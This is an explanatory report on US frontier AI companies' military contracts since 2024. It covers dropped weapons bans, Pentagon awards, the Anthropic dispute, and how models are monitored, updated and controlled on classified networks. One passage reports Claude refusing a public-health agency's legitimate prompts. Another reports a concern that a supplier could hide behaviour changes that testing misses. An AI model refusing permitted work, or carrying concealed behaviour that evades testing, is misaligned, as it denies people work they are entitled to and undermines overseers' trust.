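# Frontier AI companies' defense contracts since 2024 and militaries' demand for national control of their suppliers

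## How frontier AI companies came to work for militaries

Since 2024, the American companies that build the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, have taken on defense and intelligence work. They have opened their products to the armed forces, built special versions for security agencies and signed agreements with the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025). This matters for a proposal to slow the competition between states over AI, in which several countries would develop advanced AI together for civilian purposes so that none has to rush for fear of another getting there first. Militaries also want AI, and they are used to controlling their equipment. If they insist on controlling their AI too, it is unclear whether a joint civilian project can ease the race between states.

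A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the newest model behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. Its weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run it. Meta, for instance, publishes the weights of its Llama models, so a company can download Llama and use it without sending any queries to Meta. A joint civilian project is a proposed body through which several states would develop frontier AI together for non-military purposes. For example, ten governments might pool money and data centers to train a model for medical research.

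If those ten governments offered their model to outsiders and voted on who could use it and for what, they would be running an internationally governed supplier, meaning a provider whose rules and access terms several states set together. One of the ten might distrust the vote and pay a domestic firm to train a second model for its army. That model would be a national substitute, which a state builds or buys at home to avoid depending on an outside supplier. The army would want sovereign control, the ability to run, change, replace and direct a system without another party's consent. It would have that control if it kept the weights on its own computers, could retrain them and needed nobody's permission for a new use, but not if it rented a model over the internet on terms the seller could change.

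Each national substitute for a frontier AI supplier adds another program outside the joint one and gives neighboring countries another reason to start their own. It therefore matters a good deal what militaries will tolerate from a supplier. The United States is a natural starting point because the leading companies are there and much of the paperwork is public.

### The bans come off

The companies at first kept some distance from the armed forces. In 2018 Google employees wrote to their management about Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to detect vehicles and other objects in drone footage. They said that "Google should not be in the business of war" and asked for a policy that neither the company nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) reprints part of the letter. Employees walked out over the project,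 according to Fortune's *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (2024), and Palantir, a data-analysis company with many military customers, took up the work. That same year Google published AI principles that listed weapons among the things it would not build.

OpenAI also banned military use until 10 January 2024. Its usage policy, the contractual rules on what customers may do with its models, prohibited "weapons development" and "military and warfare" by name. The company then rewrote the policy without announcing the change, which The Intercept revealed in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). The new text still forbade customers to harm people or to "develop or use weapons", but it no longer mentioned "military and warfare". Niko Felix, a spokesperson, first said the rewrite was meant to set out clear, universal principles.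 In a later email, Felix added that OpenAI wanted to pursue certain national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had written with OpenAI researchers about the risks of military use, told The Intercept that the two policies differed in kind. The old one banned specific activities, while the new one relied on compliance with the law, which permits a lot of warfare. Two years later, the Pentagon and one of its suppliers would split over whether the law alone should set the limit. It is doubtful, though, how much the old ban had restrained anybody. The year before the policy changed, OpenAI had been unwilling to tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban, and US military personnel already seemed to be using ChatGPT-powered bots for paperwork.

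OpenAI's models reached classified networks within months through a reseller, Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. These government computer networks are cut off from the public internet and cleared for secret information. In May 2024, Microsoft put GPT-4 on its cloud for top-secret government work. Fortune (2024) reported that in August Microsoft joined with Palantir to sell the two companies' AI services as a bundle to military and intelligence customers. That deal took OpenAI's models onto the classified networks.

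Meta came next, in November 2024, when Clegg (2024), then its president of global affairs, announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* that the company was making Llama available to US defense and national security agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin, Anduril and Palantir. His examples ranged from aircraft maintenance records to Scale AI's work on adapting Llama for "planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities". Llama is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download the published weights and run them, so Meta was giving the agencies permission to use files they could already have downloaded.

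On 1 November Reuters had reported that Chinese researchers, some of them affiliated with the People's Liberation Army, had used a Llama model for military purposes without permission. CNAS's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* (2024) describes the calls for restrictions on open models that quickly followed in Washington. The episode is an early sign that a supplier's terms do little to control how a model is used once others have its weights.

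The same month, Anthropic and Palantir announced that US intelligence and defense agencies could now use the Claude 3 and 3.5 models inside Palantir's software on Amazon's cloud. The environment was accredited at Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's cloud security level for secret data. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, called his company the first industry partner to bring Claude to classified environments.

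OpenAI followed on 4 December by partnering with Anduril, a maker of military hardware and software. Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024) reports that the two planned to train OpenAI's models on Anduril's drone data to "detect, assess and respond to" airborne threats in real time. The companies presented the work as defensive, a way to protect US and allied personnel from attack by unmanned aircraft, in a release carried in ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024). It was still the closest to combat of the three deals that winter, and OpenAI signed it less than eleven months after dropping the words "military and warfare".

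In February 2025, Google replaced its 2018 principles with three broad tenets on innovation, responsibility and collaboration. It announced the change in *Responsible AI*, a post mostly about its yearly safety report. The new principles dropped the list of things Google would not build, which had included weapons. Google instead promised to stay consistent with international law and human rights and to assess, case by case, whether benefits "substantially outweigh" risks. Employees had asked for a flat exclusion in 2018, and the old list had given them something close to one for seven years.

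### Government models and the awards of 2025

Once the bans were gone, the companies began building government models, which are versions of their commercial models adapted for state users. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Gov in January 2025. The Pentagon had Anthropic's equivalent, Claude Gov, by March 2025 through the platforms of Anthropic's partners, according to the undisputed facts in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in the later lawsuit between Anthropic and the government. The public first learned of Claude Gov in June, when Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) described models built on feedback from government users and already used by agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security".

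A civilian case illustrates why a security agency would want its own version of Claude. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial Claude in 2025 when the model refused some of its prompts. Refusing a stranger's questions about pathogens may be sensible, but similar refusals get in the way of people whose job is to fight epidemics. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to fix the problem, and the court found no evidence in the record of malice or even negligence.

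On 16 June 2025 OpenAI launched OpenAI for Government, which brought together its public-sector work, including ChatGPT Gov and existing projects with the national laboratories, NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory. It also offered custom models for national security "on a limited basis" (OpenAI, 2025). The first new partnership was a Pentagon pilot worth up to $200 million. OpenAI's examples of its uses were health care for service members, program and acquisition data, and cyber defense, but the Pentagon's description also included warfighting. Asked about limits, an OpenAI official told Breaking Defense that every use had to comply with the company's policies, which still prohibited developing or using weapons (*‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO*, 2025).

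A month later, on 14 July, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced agreements with Anthropic, Google and xAI on the same scale as OpenAI's. The purpose was to develop "agentic" workflows for warfighting, intelligence and office work. In these workflows, a model carries out a series of tasks instead of answering one question at a time. The office also said it was embedding AI models in platforms the military already used, including the Maven Smart System, which grew out of the project that Google's employees had opposed in 2018.

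xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used the day to launch a government suite of its own. xAI (2025) promised custom models for national security, engineers with security clearances, and models "soon available in classified and other restricted environments". The timing was awkward. A week earlier, as Mathews (2025), in *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*, pointed out, an update had led xAI's chatbot Grok to produce racist comments and to call itself "MechaHitler".

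News reports valued these deals at $200 million each, or $800 million together, but these figures are ceilings, and the Pentagon has committed very little of the money. The War Department's contract notice for Google lists a value of $200,000,000, with $1,999,998 obligated (legally committed) at signing. The notices for OpenAI and Anthropic give the same two figures. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* reported at the time that the rest was not guaranteed. In March 2026, HigherGov, a database of federal contracts, showed a total of $2.0 million obligated on OpenAI's contract, about 1 percent of the ceiling, and a potential value one dollar higher than at signing.

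Sources also differ on how long the awards last. Anthropic described its agreement as running for two years, and the HigherGov record for it ends in July 2027, but the Pentagon's notices estimated completion by July 2026. OpenAI's agreement was due to end in June 2026 until an amendment added a year. The four awards do not mean that the companies have received $800 million. They also don't cover everything the Pentagon spends on these companies' models, since it also gets access to them through Microsoft, Palantir and Amazon.

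### GenAI.mil and the agreements of May 2026

The awards paid for prototypes. In December 2025, the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil for everyday use, a portal meant to give more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial AI for unclassified work. Google's Gemini was available at launch. Officials said that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would follow soon, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

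OpenAI announced on 9 February 2026 that it was joining GenAI.mil, but ChatGPT did not go live on the portal until 31 August, the same day as Grok. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) describes months of security testing before ChatGPT's launch. Both models had by then cleared Impact Level 5, the highest grade for sensitive data that is not classified. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) treats the two additions as part of a wider push to bring AI into everyday military work. The portal already had almost 1.7 million users in early July, more than half of the intended total, according to *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026). Gemini was the only frontier model available on the portal for almost nine months, although officials often speak of a diverse suite of models.

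Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began in the fall of 2025, when the two sides started to discuss putting Claude on the GenAI.mil portal. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and accept an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the military use a model for anything the law allows. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. The US District Court for the Northern District of California lists these facts as undisputed. Claude was never added to the portal, and on 27 February 2026 the administration ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The parties were still in court over the dispute late in the year.

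In June 2025, OpenAI's usage policies, including their weapons ban, governed the Pentagon's use of its models. By 2026, the company's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* described the models as having built-in safeguards "supporting all lawful uses". This wording was very close to the Pentagon's own contract language, though OpenAI had a blanket ban on military work two years earlier.

The Pentagon widened its classified AI work on 1 May 2026, when it announced that eight companies had agreed to put their AI on its networks classified secret and above "for lawful operational use". They were Google, OpenAI, SpaceX, Reflection, NVIDIA and the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Oracle. SpaceX was included because it had taken over xAI, and with it Grok. Some early reports listed fewer companies. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified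 work* (2026), published that morning, counted six new deals and one with Google from earlier in the week, but left out Oracle. Oracle (2026) published its own notice the same day.

The agreements cover Impact Level 6 and what officials call Impact Level 7, which Breaking Defense (2026) explains as a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems. The Washington Examiner reported that OpenAI and SpaceX tools were already in use for military scenarios and that the new terms opened them to daily operations. The number of suppliers changed, and Anthropic was not among them. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026) placed the deals in the context of that winter's dispute. The War Department did not name Anthropic, but it wrote that American leadership depends on developers who "enable the full and effective use of their capabilities",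 and it promised an architecture that "prevents AI vendor lock", so that no single supplier becomes too hard to replace.

### Why the companies moved

The companies mostly gave geopolitical reasons for working with militaries. Google described a global competition for AI leadership in which "democracies should lead". Anthropic argued that democracies have to keep their technological lead to guard against authoritarian misuse. Clegg wanted American open models to prevail over Chinese ones, arguing that the world would settle on an open standard whether or not the United States took part. xAI said it wanted to give something back to the country that had made the company possible.

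OpenAI also gave a reason that is less about rivals, arguing that only companies that take part can "help shape the technical norms" for government use of AI. The argument deserves some weight, though Anthropic's experience counts against it. In July 2025 Anthropic said its "strict usage policies" made Claude especially suited to sensitive national security work, but within eight months it had lost the customer over two of those policies.

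Money is another possible motive. Palazzolo, in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You*, interpreted OpenAI's decision to drop its ban as a way into the lucrative defense technology market. The awards themselves are very unlikely to have been the attraction. Breaking Defense calculated that even the full $200 million would have been 2 percent of the $10 billion in annual revenue that OpenAI claimed in June 2025, and only a hundredth of the $200 million was actually committed. OpenAI also offered ChatGPT to federal agencies for $1 each through the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole US government, as GSA (2025) announced that August. xAI offered a price of 42 cents the following month (GSA 2025). The companies seem to have set these prices to win a customer, much more likely in the hope of larger contracts later than from a need for income now.

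Meta had a more specific interest. Meyer (2024), in *Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*, interpreted the Llama announcement as part of the fight over whether Washington would keep allowing companies to publish their models' weights. The timing fits that interpretation, because a leading member of Congress had just called for a law that could have effectively barred American developers from doing so, and a model is harder to ban when defense contractors such as Lockheed Martin are using it. Each company therefore had its own interest in finding the patriotic reasons convincing, though this doesn't show that those reasons were insincere.

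The Pentagon had changed its mind about generative AI as well. In November 2023, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks still held that most of the AI on offer was not mature enough to satisfy the department's ethical principles. A Pentagon task force studied generative AI for almost 18 months and in December 2024 gave it what Breaking Defense calls its blessing, with precautions. The Marine Corps remained wary, telling its people to "distrust and verify all outputs". The Pentagon's new willingness to buy partly explains why the companies sought military work when they did.

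Critics have questioned whether military work can be separated from work on weapons. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who has studied AI since the 1970s, told The Intercept that it would be "disingenuous" to help build warfighting platforms while claiming no part in weapons, because a weapon includes the command systems around it. The drone-defense deal with Anduril, signed at the end of that year, is the kind of work she meant. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thought the new wording was too vague to show how OpenAI would enforce it. Khlaaf argued that language models make things up and that their errors in war would add to civilian deaths. Anthropic gave a similar reason in 2026 for keeping Claude out of lethal autonomous warfare, so the objection is not limited to people who oppose all defense work.

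Employees objected on different grounds. The signatories of the Maven letter argued that Google should not be involved in war at all, rather than that the technology was too unreliable for it. Business Law Today treats such objections as a practical problem for any AI developer that takes defense contracts, since many of its staff joined to build AI, not to work on military procurement. Employee pressure is also the only form of pressure in this history that demonstrably changed a company's conduct, but the change did not last. In July 2025, Mathews wrote that Silicon Valley's taboo on working with the Defense Department had fallen away.

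### The Pentagon's suppliers in late 2026

The Pentagon now has two main channels for frontier AI, the unclassified portal and the classified networks, and the same three model builders are present in both.

| Supplier | On GenAI.mil (unclassified) | In the classified-network agreements of 1 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini, since December 2025 | Yes |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT, since 31 August 2026 | Yes |
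| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Grok, since 31 August 2026 | Yes |
| Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle | No model of their own | Yes |
| NVIDIA, Reflection | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Claude planned, never added | No |

Of the eight companies on the classified list, only Google, OpenAI and SpaceX are comparable, independent suppliers of frontier models. If one of them fell out with the Pentagon as Anthropic did, the department would have two left. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle are on the list largely as cloud companies that run other firms' models, and Microsoft resells OpenAI's. NVIDIA is mainly a chipmaker, though it also publishes open-weight models, and Reflection is a young company that set out to build such models. Meta is not on the list, but contractors that downloaded Llama after November 2024 still have their copies. All eight companies are American, and when officials speak of a diverse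 suite of AI, they mean diversity within what the War Department calls the "American technology stack".

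## What the defense contracts and classified deployments contain

When the Pentagon announced its AI awards, it named the suppliers and the sums but gave few of the terms. More of the terms became public in September 2026, after the news site The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained over 400 pages of records, with much of the text blacked out by the government. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* covers the four awards made in summer 2025 to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and their later amendments. Court filings in Anthropic's lawsuit and the companies' own statements fill some of the gaps, mostly about how a model works once it is on a classified network.

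### The prototype agreements

All four awards are for prototypes. The Pentagon describes OpenAI's as a "fixed amount, prototype, other transaction agreement" in the official notice, which HigherGov reproduces. Congress lets the Pentagon sign other transaction agreements outside most of the ordinary procurement rules, largely to attract companies that don't usually sell to it. The two sides negotiate many terms that a standard contract would fix in advance. If a prototype succeeds and the Pentagon held a competition for the original award, it can generally move to a production deal with the same company without holding another. HigherGov lists the competition for OpenAI's award as full and open.

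The companies agreed to build tools that "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", a description that seems to cover almost any military software. Potential uses range from logistics and intelligence to automated decisions and "warfighting".

Much of the paperwork covers sharing information rather than supplying software. All four agreements include a clause under which the Pentagon may give the companies benchmark datasets (standard tests for scoring a model) built around military tasks. A company that knows how the Pentagon will score a model can train its next one to do well on those tasks. The Pentagon may also brief the companies on missions, threats and its plans for adopting AI. In return, the companies brief the Pentagon on how their models perform and where they expect the technology to go, and they comment on its AI strategy. Google also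 agreed to report on the "AI tactics and techniques of adversaries", in both classified and unclassified settings.

The companies' engineers and policy experts also take part in tabletop exercises, playing through simulated scenarios with Pentagon officials. The companies must provide "risk forecasting", or predictions of the dangers that the next generation of models may bring, so that the Pentagon can "avoid strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, the safety engineer who criticized OpenAI's policy change in 2024 and is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that this is a conflict of interest. In her view, the companies' forecasts have offered little evidence and favored risks that flatter the industry, and independent assessors should do the work. The Pentagon has a reason to ask the companies, since they know their unreleased models better than any outsider could,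 but it would be unwise to rely on their forecasts when deciding whether to buy from them.

Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at the University of Cambridge, thought the papers cast doubt on the limits AI companies say they have set. The contracts provide for refining models for "autonomous systems", while Anthropic and OpenAI have spoken of firm limits on autonomous weapons. But "autonomous systems" could include an unarmed drone or a program that patches software, so the phrase doesn't show that either company broke its own limits.

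The redactions hide the information most needed to judge those limits. As the project grew, the Pentagon added items to its purchase list, and the government withheld their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. OpenAI's amendment of 27 February 2026, which extended its agreement to classified networks, provides for company engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations. It also has a section called "System Oversight", which the government blacked out entirely. The released papers for Google and xAI contain no such section, but the government had not yet handed over their agreements for classified networks, which may include one.

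### Rights in data and software

A buyer who wants to change a system needs legal permission as well as a copy. Business Law Today cites a 2006 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress. The auditors found that the Army and Air Force had trouble changing how they maintained some equipment, including vehicles and the C-17 and F-22 aircraft, because they had not acquired the rights to the technical data.

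In August 2025 the Pentagon published a guide to help its contracting officers avoid the same problem with AI. The Pentagon usually seeks rights to the data needed to operate, maintain and install a system and to train people to use it. Those rights do not usually cover upgrades, so that work tends to stay with the original maker, producing the "vendor lock" that officials complain about. If the same terms applied to a language model, the Pentagon could run the weights for as long as it liked but would need the company's agreement to retrain them.

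The guide sets out general policy, not the terms of these four awards. The Intercept's reports don't mention how the companies and the Pentagon divided the rights. Other transaction agreements leave this largely to negotiation, so the division may differ from one company to another.

### The "minimal refusal rates" dispute

One released document, an updated version of OpenAI's agreement labeled P00003, caused a dispute of its own. The items OpenAI was to deliver include the testing and refinement of "OpenAI Mission Models", which the document defines as models for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". A model refuses when it declines to carry out a request. For example, the consumer version of ChatGPT refuses to help rank targets for drone strikes, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*.

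OpenAI denies that it accepted the phrase. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the document appeared to be an earlier Pentagon draft, and that the Pentagon removed the wording after OpenAI rejected it. But The Intercept had asked only for final, executed documents, and nothing in the release was marked as a draft. A separate page that both sides signed on 6 February 2026 indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded P00003.

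A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Within hours, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told its reporters to disregard the confirmation. Days later the lawyer wrote that the document "was not the final version" and promised the correct one, without giving a date. Pentagon spokesperson Jacob Bliss then said that the phrase appears in no "active" contract with OpenAI.

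Nobody disputes that the Pentagon asked for the phrase, since OpenAI's own denial depends on it. Whether OpenAI ever agreed is still open. The signature page is weaker evidence than it looks, because it shows that the two sides agreed to a document called P00003 and not which text that document contained. Bliss's statement would be true even if an earlier, superseded contract had included the phrase, but Evans's denial rules that out. Publishing the final text would settle the matter, and neither side has done so. The 27 February amendment has the same heading on mission models, and the government redacted everything under it. (The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over the use of its articles to train ChatGPT, as it discloses.)

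Khlaaf took "minimal refusal" to mean a model with few or no safeguards. The phrase could also have a milder meaning, since most government customers probably want what the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention wanted from Claude, a model that answers legitimate questions in their field. But the definition in P00003 does not distinguish refusals that obstruct lawful work from refusals that prevent serious harm.

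### How a model gets onto a classified network

Claude Gov, Anthropic's government model, is the best-documented case because of the lawsuit *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. The account below follows the 27 August 2026 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

To support classified projects, a company needs a facility clearance, which comes before any check of its model. The Pentagon's counterintelligence and security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it one at the Top Secret level. Cloud services need separate authorization. In June 2025 the government cleared Claude for its most sensitive unclassified workloads. Palantir and Amazon already had an accredited environment for secret data.

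Partners that provided Claude to the Pentagon through their platforms also had to accept Anthropic's usage policy. By January 2026 Anthropic had made this policy much less restrictive than the commercial version, allowing offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

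Anthropic then hands the model to the Pentagon or to a prime contractor, the company that holds the main contract and hires subcontractors. Its part in the deployment ends there. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test the model's security and run their own evaluations. They give the model prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its answers with those of earlier models and people. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises the tests, though it responds to feedback. If the results are good enough, the Pentagon approves the model for operational use.

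From then on the model is static and does not learn from what users type. Anthropic cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see the prompts. Claude Gov has a monitoring tool that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the tool cannot block anything. The usage policy is therefore, in the court's words, "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic has no technical means to enforce it and cannot directly see whether the Pentagon complies. According to The Intercept, when Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used his company's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

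To change Claude Gov, Anthropic has to train a new model, because language models cannot be patched like ordinary software. The cloud providers and the Pentagon then test the new model from the beginning before it replaces the old one.

These findings are about as well supported as public evidence on a classified system can be, although much of the technical detail comes from a sworn declaration by an Anthropic executive, Thiyagu Ramasamy. The government did not rebut the declaration, and relied on his description of the testing in its own arguments. In an earlier memorandum, dated 2 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". The court found nothing in the record to explain how Anthropic could do that, and by the summer the government had stopped arguing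 that it could.

The government still argued that Anthropic could secretly change a model's behavior before delivering it. Testing might not catch such a change, especially if it appears only in rare circumstances. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California answered that many suppliers could slip unwanted functions into their updates, and that the government had given no reason to suspect Anthropic in particular. A month later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld a parallel exclusion of Claude under a different law. It found "ample support" for the exclusion, with one judge dissenting, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.

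An earlier description of Claude Gov conflicts with the August ruling. In *A Tale of Three Contracts* (March 2026), the blogger Zvi wrote, from public and private sources, that Anthropic's engineers could monitor queries and that Claude Gov had classifiers (separate programs that screen a model's inputs or outputs) that could refuse requests outright. The sworn account is better evidence because the government had strong reason to contradict it and did not. Zvi also wrote that Claude Gov could itself refuse requests. This is compatible with the ruling, because refusals learned in training are part of the model's weights and need no connection to the company.

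Removing a model takes longer than approving a contract. In early March 2026 the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its components 180 days to take Anthropic's products off their systems. A court suspended the order that month but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers, and it continued replacing Anthropic's products. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). He said users of the Maven Smart System, which had switched months earlier, liked the newer ChatGPT models "a lot better" and found Grok much faster, though he was not a neutral judge. He also said that relying on a single model from any company had been a mistake because the industry leader changes so often.

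### What OpenAI and Google kept

OpenAI describes a different arrangement for its classified work in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the day after the signing. The company said its models would run only in the cloud and never on "edge devices", such as a computer aboard a drone. OpenAI would run the safety software around the models and update its classifiers, with "full discretion" over both. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances would stay involved. The company contrasted this with other labs that, it said, had cut back their technical safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies.

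If that description is right, the Pentagon accepted a kind of live technical control by OpenAI that Anthropic never had over Claude Gov. This seems hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's complaint that Anthropic was seeking a veto. OpenAI has given the only public account of the control, and the amendment's redacted oversight section may be relevant to how it works.

The contract language that OpenAI published lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes". It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon writes its own policy, so it could in principle loosen that limit by itself. OpenAI responds that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood at signing. Zvi reported that nearly all the legal opinions he had seen rejected this reading. He thought there was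 a case for it on autonomous weapons, because the text cites a Pentagon directive by its date.

On 2 March the two sides added a ban on deliberately tracking or monitoring Americans, including with data bought from commercial brokers. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement before using the service. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army whom Zvi quotes, thought the new text was an improvement if both sides acted in good faith, but he showed how a hostile government lawyer could get around it. "Surveillance" has a narrow meaning in US intelligence law, so the lawyer could argue that searching data the government has already bought is only analysis. A single search that names no target also might not count as "tracking" or "monitoring".

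It is also unclear what happens if OpenAI's classifiers block a request that the Pentagon considers lawful. OpenAI says it will not deploy a model without safeguards, and that it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms. But terminating might be difficult. Business Law Today explains that standard defense contracts require a supplier to keep working during a dispute, although an other transaction agreement need not include that clause.

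Google signed its own amendment in late April 2026, allowing the use of its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", Tom's Hardware reported. Most of the public terms come from a report by The Information. Google and the Pentagon agreed that Gemini should not be used for mass surveillance of Americans or to run autonomous weapons without proper human control, according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*. In the same agreement, Google disclaims any right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making" and must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

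In a statement published by 9to5Google, Google repeated its commitment on surveillance and autonomous weapons but did not discuss the filters. Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, publicly criticized the missing veto and the promise to change the filters, according to Fortune (2026). Google can still decide which work to seek, and in February it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon competition for drone-swarm software after an internal ethics review.

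Fortune described the companies' terms as similar, while Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) called Google's contract more permissive than OpenAI's. Both are fair. Each company accepted all lawful uses, but OpenAI says it decides how its safeguards work, and Google reportedly has to change its safeguards on request.

### Six layers of control

These arrangements differ in the kind of control each company kept, as well as in strictness. Anthropic had firm contractual limits but no technical control over the deployed model, while OpenAI accepted broader uses and says it kept technical control. Splitting control over a military AI system into six layers, which different parties can hold, makes the arrangements easier to compare.

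A customer that possesses a model's weights has a copy of the trained model and can keep using it after a dispute with the supplier. This was true of Claude Gov, since Anthropic could not take back or disable what it had delivered. The customer's legal right to copy or retrain the model depends on the contract.

The host provides the computing power and runs the machines that the model works on. It can see the traffic, add filters and cut off access, and it determines what users can do. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home equaled four hours on government systems, partly because the GenAI.mil portal did not let users connect the models to other software or build agents.

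Control of updates covers both the ability to produce a better model, which the supplier usually has, and the right to decide when it goes into service. On a classified network, the Pentagon holds that right because it tests and approves each new model. If a supplier leaves, the old model keeps working but falls behind its rivals, possibly within months.

Trained behavior is everything a model has learned to do or avoid, including its refusals. The party that trains the model determines this behavior, and the customer can test it but cannot inspect it line by line like ordinary computer code. The P00003 dispute and the government's remaining argument against Anthropic in the district court were both about this layer. Filters that run alongside a model, such as OpenAI's classifiers, belong to the hosting layer because whoever runs the machines can change them without retraining the model.

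Contractual use limits are a customer's promises about how it will use a model. They bind the customer only to the extent that someone can detect a breach and respond to it. Anthropic had no technical means of doing either with Claude Gov, though it could decline to supply the next model.

A state has legal jurisdiction over a supplier when it can give the supplier orders through its laws and courts. In February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defense, to make the company supply Claude without restrictions. No foreign customer could have made this threat, which Hegseth did not carry out.

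| Layer | Commercial online service | Government model on a classified network | Open-weight model run at home | Nationally built model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possession of weights | Supplier | Supplier, with a copy held by the military or its contractor | The user, and anyone else who downloads them | The state or its domestic builder |
| Hosting and computing power | Supplier or its cloud provider | The military, a cleared cloud provider or a prime contractor; OpenAI says it runs its own safety software there | The user | The state or its domestic contractor |
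| Updates | Supplier, at a time it chooses | Supplier trains the new model; the military approves it | Publisher releases new models; the user decides whether to adopt them | The state or its domestic builder |
| Trained behavior | Supplier | Supplier, after testing and requests by the military | Publisher at first; the user can retrain its copy | The state or its domestic builder |
| Contractual use limits | Supplier's usage policy | Negotiated between supplier and military | Publisher's license, which is hard to enforce | Whatever the state agrees with its builder |
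| Jurisdiction over the supplier | Supplier's home state | Supplier's home state | Publisher's home state, with little reach over copies already abroad | The state itself |

The table shows the usual arrangement, but individual contracts can differ. Google has reportedly promised to adjust its filters, which would give the Pentagon some of the control that OpenAI says it kept. A domestically built model can also depend on foreign suppliers, for example if it runs on imported chips.

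Jurisdiction matters a lot to the Pentagon because its supplier is American. It can leave training and updates to private companies, as it does under what the War Department calls a "commercial-first" approach, and still have American law behind it. If another country's military ran the same model on the same kind of isolated network under an identical contract, the supplier would still answer to the US government.

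## The case that a military will refuse a supplier that can restrict it

The Pentagon has legal power over Anthropic that no foreign government has, yet it still refused to accept two limits on how it could use Claude. Officials defended the refusal with an argument about who may decide on the use of force. The argument concerned an American company, but it seems to apply even more strongly to an internationally governed supplier, whose rules would come partly from foreign governments. If the argument holds, any military that can afford a national substitute will want one.

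### No veto for suppliers

The argument starts from the fact that voters elect the president and Congress but not the executives of AI companies. The president commands the armed forces and appoints the people who run them, and Congress writes the laws those people must follow. When Secretary of War Pete Hegseth broke with Anthropic on 27 February 2026, he wrote that the commander-in-chief and the public should decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". A little over an hour earlier, President Trump had posted that the decision about how the military fights "belongs to YOUR COMMANDER-IN-CHIEF". The US District Court for the Northern District of California reproduced both posts in its August ruling.

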